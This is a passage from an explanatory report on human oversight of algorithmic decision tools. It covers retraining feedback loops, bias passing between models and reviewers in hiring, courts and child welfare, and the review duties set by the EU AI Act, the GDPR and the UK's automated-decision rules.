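People who worked without advice for the same pay scored 90.9%. Those who saw recommendations from the worst model, which scored 72%, got 89.4%, which was not significantly lower. Those who saw the best model's recommendations scored 92.6%. People improved on the worst model by more than 17 points, but on the best by only about half a point, which was not significantly different from zero, so the researchers treat about 92% as a stable point. A firm that started with the 72% model would get most of the way there in one round of retraining, since with perfect learning its next model would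 score 89.4%.

That estimate is less certain than it looks. The 92% model was the best in the study, so the study didn't test what people would do with a better one. When the researchers counted only perfect solutions, people improved on all six models and no stable point appeared. The researchers also didn't run the retraining loop. To save money, they trained the six models on computed best solutions instead of participants' answers, and drew straight lines between the six results. They later confirmed that models trained on participants' answers covered a similar range of scores, but those models might make different mistakes, and people might react to them differently.

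The screen showed participants the value of their own selection next to that of the recommendation, yet they sometimes submitted the less valuable one. Always submitting the better of the two would have required no extra thought and would have raised the stable point. As the models improved, participants followed them more often, but when they departed from a recommendation, they were more likely to do worse than it. A reviewer with constant c and f would show the same pattern as the model improved, so this need not mean that participants' judgement deteriorated.

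Paying for performance made no significant difference to the scores of participants without advice. Separate groups earned a bonus of 0, 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point they scored above 70%, and the group averages ranged from 88.6% to 90.0%. The researchers did not vary the bonus for people who had advice, so concluding that payment would not move the stable point requires assuming that payment matters at least as much without advice as with it.

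### How bias builds up over successive models

Group bias can grow from one model to the next even while accuracy improves. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) illustrates this with photographs of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, who cannot be told apart by sight. A model trained for accuracy will label all of them nurses, because that guess is right most often. If the developer then adds as many model-labelled photographs to the training data as there were originals, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that labelled a random two thirds of the new photographs as nurses would keep the share at 67% but would be right less often.

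Taori and Hashimoto derive a limit on this growth. Each retraining adds m examples with human labels and k with labels from the current model. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ, on average, from the bias in its training data. The model's expected bias then never differs from that of the original human labels by more than

(m + k)δ/m

A simplified calculation shows where the bound comes from. If a share r = k/(m + k) of the data carries the last model's labels, the extra bias δ adds rδ in the next round, r²δ in the round after that, and so on. The total is δ + rδ + r²δ + … = δ/(1 − r). If δ is 2 percentage points and models supply 80% of the new labels, bias can grow by at most 10 points, or 4 points if they supply half.

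The bound assumes that δ does not increase as the dataset grows, that the mix of inputs stays the same, and that human labels always come from the same source, unaffected by the model. It is also useless when δ is large. In one experiment, Taori and Hashimoto used photographs of people doing activities in which women predominated. Women made up 70% of the subjects, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points. At that value, the bound exceeds 100% female predictions even if models supply only half the new labels. After 16 rounds, the share of female predictions had reached 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. In an easier task, where half the pictures showed dogs, the share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 and 0.3 points respectively, and the models' overall accuracy improved.

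This problem can affect a hospital even if a clinician signs every report. If every signed report counted as an independent human decision, k would be zero in the formula and bias could never exceed δ. But if clinicians form their own view in a random 20% of cases and otherwise keep the model's recommendation, their reports have the same make-up as a dataset in which models supply 80% of the labels, and the limit is 5δ. If they never judge a case independently, m is effectively zero and the formula gives no limit.

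In practice, clinicians don't choose at random which cases to think about. If they correct the model's errors more often for one group than for another, they can add a bias that the formula leaves out. Taori and Hashimoto leave such interactive use to future work. To find its own m, a hospital would need to record which readings clinicians made before they saw the model's output.

### When outcomes mislead

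Developers can keep a model from copying reviewers' decisions by training it on what happened afterwards, such as whether a borrower repaid or a patient deteriorated. But the decisions can also distort the records of these outcomes. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and distinguishes five kinds of feedback loop by what the decision changes.

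| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward next time | People from a group with low admission rates stop applying to a college |
| Individual | The person | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The measurements that the model uses | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns only about the people it hired |
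| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

Several loops can operate at once, and they do not always increase bias. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a content platform's data at first understated one group's interest in an item. Users' responses to recommendations corrected this error over time through the feature loop.

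When a model is retrained on decisions it influenced, its developers have selective labels, meaning outcomes for only those cases that received a certain decision. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants and follows a model that approves 600 and refuses 400. Of those approved, 570 repay and 30 default, so the model appears to be 95% accurate. If 300 of the 400 refused applicants would also have repaid, its accuracy across all 1,000 is 67%, but the bank has no record of those 300 mistakes, so retraining on the approved loans can't correct them.

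*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusual data from a real lender, including loans approved at random, which show how applicants in general repay. Testing models on previously accepted applicants gave misleading results. Filling in likely outcomes for refused applicants before training brought only modest gains. It worked better to estimate a model's performance on accepted and refused applicants together, using prior knowledge of how often the refused would default. The results suggest that using this method to decide how many applicants to accept would raise profit by about 8%.

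Reviewers can make selective labels harder to correct. If a bank always follows its model, analysts know why each outcome is missing and can try to adjust for it. But Kozodoi and colleagues point out that staff may also refuse someone the model would approve, for instance because of a court judgment over an unpaid debt. If the data don't include the judgment, analysts can't account for it. The bank also never learns whether the override was right, because it never makes the loan. It eventually finds out only when a reviewer approves someone the model would refuse.

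Outcomes are also misleading when a reviewer acts on a correct warning and prevents the predicted harm. In the invented ward of 1,000 patients, the well-calibrated model flagged 150 patients, including 35 of the 62 who would deteriorate. Suppose the nurses reach the flagged patients early and prevent 20 of those 35 deteriorations. In the records, 15 of the 150 flags now appear correct, or 10% instead of 23%. The model also appears to have caught 15 of 42 deteriorating patients, or 36% instead of 56%. An audit based on these records would count the 20 successes as wrong recommendations that the nurses failed to override. A new model trained on them would underestimate the risk to similar patients and might stop flagging them.

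In a preprint, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how a model's measured performance changes when clinicians act on its predictions. They took a published model that uses health records and altered the records as if clinicians had treated more flagged patients and prevented some bad outcomes. As treatment became more common and more effective, the model's AUROC fell considerably, although its predictions did not change. In a second simulation, patients became more likely to receive treatment after the model was introduced. When the probability of treatment had risen by 0.16, the observed share of at-risk patients who were flagged had a relative error of about 40%, and the observed share of flags that were correct had a relative error of about 65%.

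The opposite can happen when acting on a prediction makes it come true. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will do badly even with treatment, her doctors withhold the treatment, and she does badly. The record matches the prediction even if treatment would have saved her. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies which models can cause this kind of harm while still ranking patients well. It also finds that worse ranking after deployment may be a sign that the model is helping patients. A hospital therefore can't tell whether a fall in AUROC is good or bad unless it knows what its staff did with the predictions.

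Withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients could show how good the model is, but Ansari and colleagues note that this becomes ethically doubtful once the tool is part of standard care. They propose estimating how many bad outcomes the model prevented and correcting the figures. If E is the change the model causes in the overall rate of bad outcomes, the true share of correct flags is the observed share minus (E divided by the share of patients flagged). On the invented ward, the nurses prevented 20 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients, so E is −2%, and the formula gives 10% + 2%/15%, or about 23%, which matches the true share in the example.

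The correction tracked the true values closely in simulations, but a real hospital would have to estimate E from data on which patients received treatment and how they fared. Clinicians tend to treat sicker patients, and no test can confirm that analysts have accounted for every such difference between treated and untreated patients. The formula also assumes that the model affects clinicians only through its alerts. If clinicians are less likely to look for a problem when no alert appears, as the experiments on omission errors suggest, the model will also harm some patients it never flagged, and the correction will miss that harm.

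## How bias passes between the model and its users

Retraining carries people's mistakes into the next model, but a model can also pass its errors to the people who use it. A clinician who works with a biased model for months may start to make the same errors herself, even when she decides before seeing its recommendation or after the hospital has switched it off. Reviewers can also introduce bias. If a reviewer overrides the model more readily for some groups of people than for others, the final decisions can be unequal even when the model's advice is even-handed.

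### A small bias that came back larger

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied how bias passes from a model to people in experiments with 1,401 participants. Bias here means a systematic error in one direction, such as calling too many faces sad.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Much of this slight bias disappeared with practice, as the share of "more sad" answers fell from 56.7% in the first block of trials to 51.9% in the later ones.

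The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. On new arrays, half of them sad, the network answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The same network trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and almost unbiased, so the bias came from the human labels. Only 63% of those labels were right, which gave the network little to learn from. As with the photographs of nurses and doctors, it could gain accuracy by favouring the more common label. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation with two made-up sets of labels. When the labels were correct except for a 3% tilt towards "more sad", the network's bias was also 3%. When the labels were random with the same tilt, the network answered "more sad" for every array.

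The network was 66% accurate, slightly better than the people it learned from. The accuracy and bias figures together imply that people were right on about 66% of the sad arrays and 60% of the happy ones, while the network was right on about 81% and 51%. Anyone who simply adopted its answers would have made fewer mistakes overall but more on happy arrays. If the arrays were two groups of patients, errors would fall for one group and rise for the other.

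A new group of 50 people judged 150 arrays alone and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 arrays with the network. For each array, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in 33% of disagreements. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that array, also shifted, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last.

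This is a problem for sequential workflows. The reviewer's first answer is independent of the advice on that case, but not of the advice she saw on earlier cases. A hospital that retrains only on these first readings could still pass some of the old model's bias to the new one. Taori and Hashimoto's limit on how far bias can grow would no longer be guaranteed either, because it assumes the model never affects the human labels.

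Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people to find out whether people influence each other in the same way. Fifty participants studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. Another 50 then worked with these participants' answers, and their own judgements did not become significantly more biased.

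The network's answers were more biased than the people's, but participants also knew which answers came from an AI. Two more groups of 50 received false information about the source of the answers.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Own "more sad" answers, first block → last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% → 61.4% |
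| AI | Person | 16.8% | 50.5% → 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% → 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | No significant change |

Participants who believed that the answers came from an AI deferred to them about twice as often or more, regardless of the true source. Both the label and the answers contributed to the growth in bias. Participants picked up even the mild bias in other people's answers when they believed a machine had produced them. However, the experiment covers only one turn of the loop, since the researchers did not train a second network on the last group's answers to see whether the bias would keep growing.

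### Consistent errors, random errors and portraits

People had a slight bias in the face task, so for the next experiment Glickman and Sharot chose a task in which people had none. In each trial, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. They then did 30 trials with each of three algorithms. One was always correct, and one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average. The third was right on average, but its answers varied so much that its typical error was as large as the biased algorithm's. Participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight the algorithm deserved before seeing its answer.

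People overestimated by 2.7 points after working with the biased algorithm, compared with 0.6 at the start. The scattered algorithm had no such effect, so people absorbed consistent errors but not random ones. Another 50 participants worked with only the biased algorithm for five blocks, or 150 trials. It raised their estimates by an average of 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's own bias, and the effect grew by about a point per block.

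Participants' average error barely changed with the biased algorithm, going from 15.0 points when they had worked alone to 14.7. An employer who tracked only their accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. With the accurate algorithm, the average error fell to 13.5 points, so people can also learn to judge better from a good model. Measured against participants' starting point, the two algorithms influenced them equally, but they believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

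The last of the main experiments used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold 44.3% of these jobs. Participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times before and 100 times after seeing the generated portraits, which appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

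This result is harder to interpret than the others because the question has no correct answer. Participants also knew that the portraits were meant to show financial managers, so some may have treated them as evidence about who does the job. Participants made their second round of choices right after seeing the images, and Glickman and Sharot do not establish how long any of these effects last.

### Errors that outlast the advice

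Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after its advice stops. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples, made of dark and light cells, and decided whether each was positive for an invented disease. The answer depended only on which colour predominated, and people working alone seldom got it wrong. The simulated AI was right for almost every kind of sample, but it was always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light.

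In the first experiment, 169 students classified 60 samples, including ten of the kind that the AI got wrong. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten, compared with 0.69 for students without it. The second and third experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, each had two phases. The table gives the error rate on the samples that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
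|---|---|---|---|
| Second | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, people made about half as many errors once they no longer had the AI, but still more than three times as many as those who had never used it. In the third, the error rate fell by only four percentage points, which was not statistically significant, even though participants had been told clearly that the AI was off.

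Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. Some of their other results favour the second. In the phase without advice, they added samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and on which the AI had never given a recommendation. People who had already worked with the AI classified more of these samples in the direction of its error than people who had not, which inattention alone would not explain. The averages were 2.91 out of five compared with 2.15 in the second experiment, and 3.72 compared with 2.65 in the third.

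Doing the task alone first did not protect people, as the last row of the table shows, although the researchers had expected it to. Knowing that the AI made mistakes was not enough either, since 58% of those who used it in the second experiment and 81% of participants in the third said they had noticed some.

"Lasting" here means for the rest of one online session. The participants were not clinicians, who have years of training and colleagues to correct them, and some copied the AI heavily while others hardly copied it at all. There is little evidence from practice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believed that the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. A hospital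 would struggle to tell this from ordinary learning, and might not want to prevent it if the model's criteria were good.

### Biased shortlists

In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they never reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The article describes an experiment on how such review affects a racially biased shortlist, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025).

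Their 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, chose candidates for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. They had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two either Black, Asian or Hispanic. Names and society memberships signalled their race. The fifth man was unqualified. The researchers included him to disguise the study's purpose and discarded any trial in which a participant picked him, so every remaining shortlist had either a white or a non-white majority. An unbiased group of participants would have produced each about half the time.

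Wilson and colleagues simulated the AI's recommendations. Neutral advice favoured one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased advice favoured both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate bias, they measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates when ranking CVs, and used those rates. They also reversed each bias, so that the advice favoured non-white candidates as strongly. The table's first column of figures shows the share of the AI's recommendations that favoured white candidates. The other columns show the share of participants' shortlists with a white majority, estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

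| Advice | AI favours white candidates | Participants, high-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74–77% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 24–26% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

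With moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. With severe bias, participants moved 9 to 15 points back towards the middle. Wilson told the University of Washington, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases", but the table suggests that they mostly accepted obvious bias too. The evidence on moderate bias is a little weaker, since three of the eight comparisons with no advice or neutral advice were not statistically significant.

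The four candidates in this experiment were equally good, so any shortlist of three was defensible, and no participant missed a wrong recommendation in the ordinary sense. Following the AI was an easy way to break the tie. Each participant also saw moderate bias in only one shortlist, where it would look like chance. The discrimination appeared only when the shortlists were combined, and finding it would have taken what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. Real applicants differ in quality, which would give recruiters more reasons of their own for choosing between them.

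Participants followed the AI about as readily when it went against racial stereotypes as when it matched them, at least for high-status jobs. Neither their explicit beliefs about race and status nor their scores on an implicit association test helped to predict their choices. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status, and taking it beforehand did shift some decisions. A low opinion of the AI gave limited protection. Participants who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6 points less likely to choose a white majority for high-status jobs when the AI strongly favoured non-white candidates. This analysis was exploratory, so it suggests the effect but does not confirm it.

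Wilson and colleagues recruited members of the public, whereas Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers followed the experiment with interviews and workshops. Participants received advice from either a generic AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. The European Commission reports that they were equally likely to follow either AI, and that their oversight did not prevent discrimination when they used the generic one. In its summary of the project, the Commission (2025) adds that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

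The professionals' choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, but their own biases still affected those choices. Improving the model therefore helped more than having professionals review a discriminatory one, but it did not guarantee equal treatment.

### How equal advice becomes unequal

Suppose a court uses a risk tool that recommends detention or release before trial. For each group of defendants, let r be the share whom the tool recommends detaining, v the share of those whom judges release anyway, and u the share of release recommendations that judges change to detention. The share who end up detained is

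D = r(1 − v) + (1 − r)u

In this invented example, the tool treats two groups of 1,000 defendants identically.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 300 | 300 |
| Judges release anyway | 30 (10%) | 15 (5%) |
| Tool recommends release | 700 | 700 |
| Judges detain anyway | 70 (10%) | 140 (20%) |
| **Detained** | **340** | **425** |

An auditor who examined only the tool would find no difference between the groups, yet judges detain 85 more people from Group B. Most of the gap comes from judges overriding release recommendations, because these are more common.

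Unequal override rates can also close a gap between groups. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups and recommends detaining 300 from Group A and 400 from Group B. If judges reverse 10% of both detention and release recommendations in each group, they detain 340 and 420 people, which reduces the tool's gap by only a fifth. To detain 340 from each group, they would have to reverse 30% of the detention recommendations for Group B and keep the other reversal rates at 10%. A difference in override rates therefore does not by itself show that judges are prejudiced.

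Overrides can differ because of selective adherence, in which people follow advice more often when it agrees with a stereotype or a belief they already hold. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*. Participants had to weigh a prediction about a teacher's performance against other evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, 605 people followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's. The second, with 904 people, found the same and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed the prediction more when it fitted a stereotype, such as a prediction of low performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

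The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the participants and timing differed from the second experiment, so the effect may also be weaker among civil servants in general, or less reliable than it first appeared.

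The researchers' first result was that they found no automation bias, meaning that people did not prefer a machine's advice to a person's, though they could still have followed wrong advice from both. In Glickman and Sharot's face task, by contrast, the AI label made people much more likely to change their answers. The tasks may explain the difference. People in the face task had half a second to look at 12 faces and little other information, whereas the Dutch participants had written evidence that contradicted the prediction.

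Risk scores can also affect judgements about some groups differently from others. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked online participants to predict defendants' risk, some with the help of a risk score. The participants were not judges, and their predictions did not affect real defendants. Using the score led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Participants were less accurate than the score even when they could see it, and they could not reliably judge its accuracy or their own.

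### What judges did with risk scores

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without a cash bond the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. The same pattern appears in the first invented example, where most of the gap arises because judges depart from lenient advice.

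Albright found a second source of inequality that doesn't require any judge to treat two defendants differently. Judges in counties with a larger white population adopted the lenient default more often than judges in counties with a larger Black population. If the judges who follow the tool see different groups of defendants from the judges who ignore it, the groups benefit unequally from its leniency. An auditor who compared overrides only within each judge's cases would miss this.

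Judges sometimes treat groups differently on purpose. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. The scores influenced sentences, but judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. These overrides look like errors when measured only against the prediction, but a judge who thinks sentences should also reflect blame would call them correct. The formula for joint accuracy can't account for that disagreement because it requires a single right answer.

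Neither study could randomly assign scores to cases, so other changes in the courts may have affected the results. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed early data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge received a pretrial risk assessment. Receiving it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on any racial differences in them. Some evidence suggested that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it classed as risky, which would widen an existing difference between the sexes.

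The trial gives some reason to doubt that risk scores inevitably make racial inequality worse once judges have discretion. But a small overall effect may also mean that judges largely ignored the assessment, in which case they would avoid passing on its biases but also miss the benefit of its better predictions. The trial compared judges with and without the assessment, and did not compare judges with the tool working alone.

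### Reviewers who corrected the score

The strongest evidence that reviewers can reduce a model's errors and group bias comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-maltreatment hotline decide which reports the county investigates. They see a risk score that a model calculates from administrative records.

A technical fault once caused the system to show some wrong scores, which let researchers compare the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

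In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions at the same kind of hotline and interviewed workers. If the county had acted on the algorithm alone, it would have investigated reports about Black children at a considerably higher rate than reports about white children. The workers' decisions left a much smaller gap. The workers said they assessed the whole situation and adjusted for things they knew the algorithm handled badly.

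These workers could check the score against the caller's allegation, which the model did not use, and against the family's records. The people in the hiring experiment had only the CVs, which gave them no reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another. That difference could explain much of the contrast between the two results, although the hotline workers also had experience, professional responsibility for the decision and colleagues to consult. The four-minute limit in the hiring experiment may have mattered too, since *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier findings that time pressure may increase over-reliance.

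Both hotline studies cover the same tool in the same agency, so they are not independent evidence that review works. Cheng and colleagues also had to estimate what the algorithm would have done alone, because the county always left the decision to people. A smaller racial gap in investigations does not show that workers chose the right families to investigate. When the county doesn't investigate a report, the child may have been safe, or may have been maltreated without anyone discovering it.

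### When review reduces group bias

In the position paper *Beyond Isolation* (2025), von Felten calls the joint effect of a biased person and a biased model "compound human-AI bias". The two biases can add up or offset each other. As with accuracy, whether a reviewer seems to reduce group bias depends on what the reviewer is compared with. When Wilson and colleagues' severely biased AI favoured white candidates for every high-status job, participants chose a white majority 90% of the time. They were 10 points less biased than the AI alone but 41 points more biased than people who had no advice. An employer could truthfully report the 10-point reduction as evidence that human review makes its hiring fairer, even though applicants would have been better off without the tool.

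Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with those of the algorithm alone. The Kentucky finding concerns a change from judges' earlier practice to a system with scores and a lenient default. Both results can hold in the same court or agency, because reviewers may soften a model's bias while still making more unequal decisions than they did before they had the model.

Reviewers seem most likely to reduce group bias when they have information that the model lacks and can see in the individual case that something is wrong. They are likely to increase the bias when the model's advice is fair but they reject it on less evidence for one group, or when only some reviewers follow the advice. If the bias is visible only across many cases, as with moderately biased shortlists, even a careful and unprejudiced reviewer has little chance of correcting it one decision at a time. A reviewer who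 has worked with the model long enough to share its bias may no longer see any reason to doubt its advice.

Equal totals can also hide a failure to correct the model's errors. In the second court example, the tool recommended detaining 400 people from Group B and 300 from Group A. The judges reversed 30% of the detention recommendations for Group B, and each group ended with 340 people detained. Suppose 100 of the 400 recommendations for Group B were mistakes and the rest were right. If the judges chose the 120 reversals at random, they would have released only about 30 of the people wrongly recommended for detention, along with about 90 of those correctly recommended. The detention rates would be equal, but about 70 people from Group B would still be in jail because of the tool's mistakes.

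## What reviewers are expected to do

None of the main laws on human review sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. They require conditions that ought to help reviewers, such as training and the authority to reject a recommendation, and leave the rest to organisations. The European Union's AI Act regulates high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people extra rights when no human really made the decision about them. Guidance for US banks covers the experts who question the model itself, and these are usually not the staff who handle individual cases.

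### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The duties below apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text that includes the 2026 amendments, lists five things the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the last column are illustrative.

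| Clause of Article 14(4) | What the reviewer must be able to do | Example: a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the model learned from few self-employed applicants, and notices if it starts refusing many more of them |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may be tempted to accept a refusal without checking it |
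| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows that "18" means an 18% probability of default, not a rank |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can approve a loan that the model would refuse |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | She can halt automatic refusals during a data fault |

Clause (d) lets the reviewer override a recommendation, but she also needs to know when to do so. Clause (b) may not help much with that, since it concerns only her awareness of automation bias. The earlier examples showed that a warning can make a reviewer more willing to override without making her better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Clause (a) is hard for one person to satisfy because many failures show up only across hundreds of cases.

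For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong, and each reviewer catches 40% of wrong matches and rejects 3% of right ones. One reviewer would let 60 wrong matches through and reject 27 right ones. Two independent reviewers would let 36 through and reject 53. Overall accuracy would hardly change, but fewer people would face action because of a false match. The benefit would be smaller if both reviewers tended to accept the same wrong matches.

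The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also use the system as the provider instructs, monitor how it works and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules under EU financial law.

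The deployer must keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be plenty for a sepsis model, because a hospital can check its predictions within weeks. But a borrower can default years after taking out a loan, so a bank that deleted its logs after six months could no longer compare most recommendations with their outcomes.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Software that flags bleeds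 on CT scans would normally fall into the second group because it is a medical device.

Systems already on the market when the Act's duties begin generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply anyway. A private company's model could therefore lose accuracy as the cases it handles change and still stay outside the rules, because nobody had redesigned it.

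### When a decision counts as "solely automated"

The AI Act can apply even when a person takes the final decision. By contrast, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

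An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

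The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court, a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation under these rules from the agency that had calculated the score, and the bank might not know enough to give her one.

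The Court set no numerical threshold for how closely a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement alone does not show that staff have stopped thinking. When a model is right 97% of the time, the reviewer in the earlier examples does best by overriding only about four cases in a thousand. A regulator who saw only her decisions would struggle to tell her from someone who approved everything unread.

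### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new articles make it easier for organisations to automate important decisions, provided they have certain safeguards in place.

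The new articles are in the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity, and bars automated decisions that rely on one of the legal grounds for using personal data. Article 22C sets out the safeguards for the person affected. Article 22D lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, define what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases.

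The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), in which ADM stands for automated decision-making, gives five criteria for a reviewer:

- She assesses the decision at a point when she can still affect the outcome.
- She is able to influence it.
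- She has the discretion and authority to change it.
- She has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- She takes into account the data and factors behind the decision.

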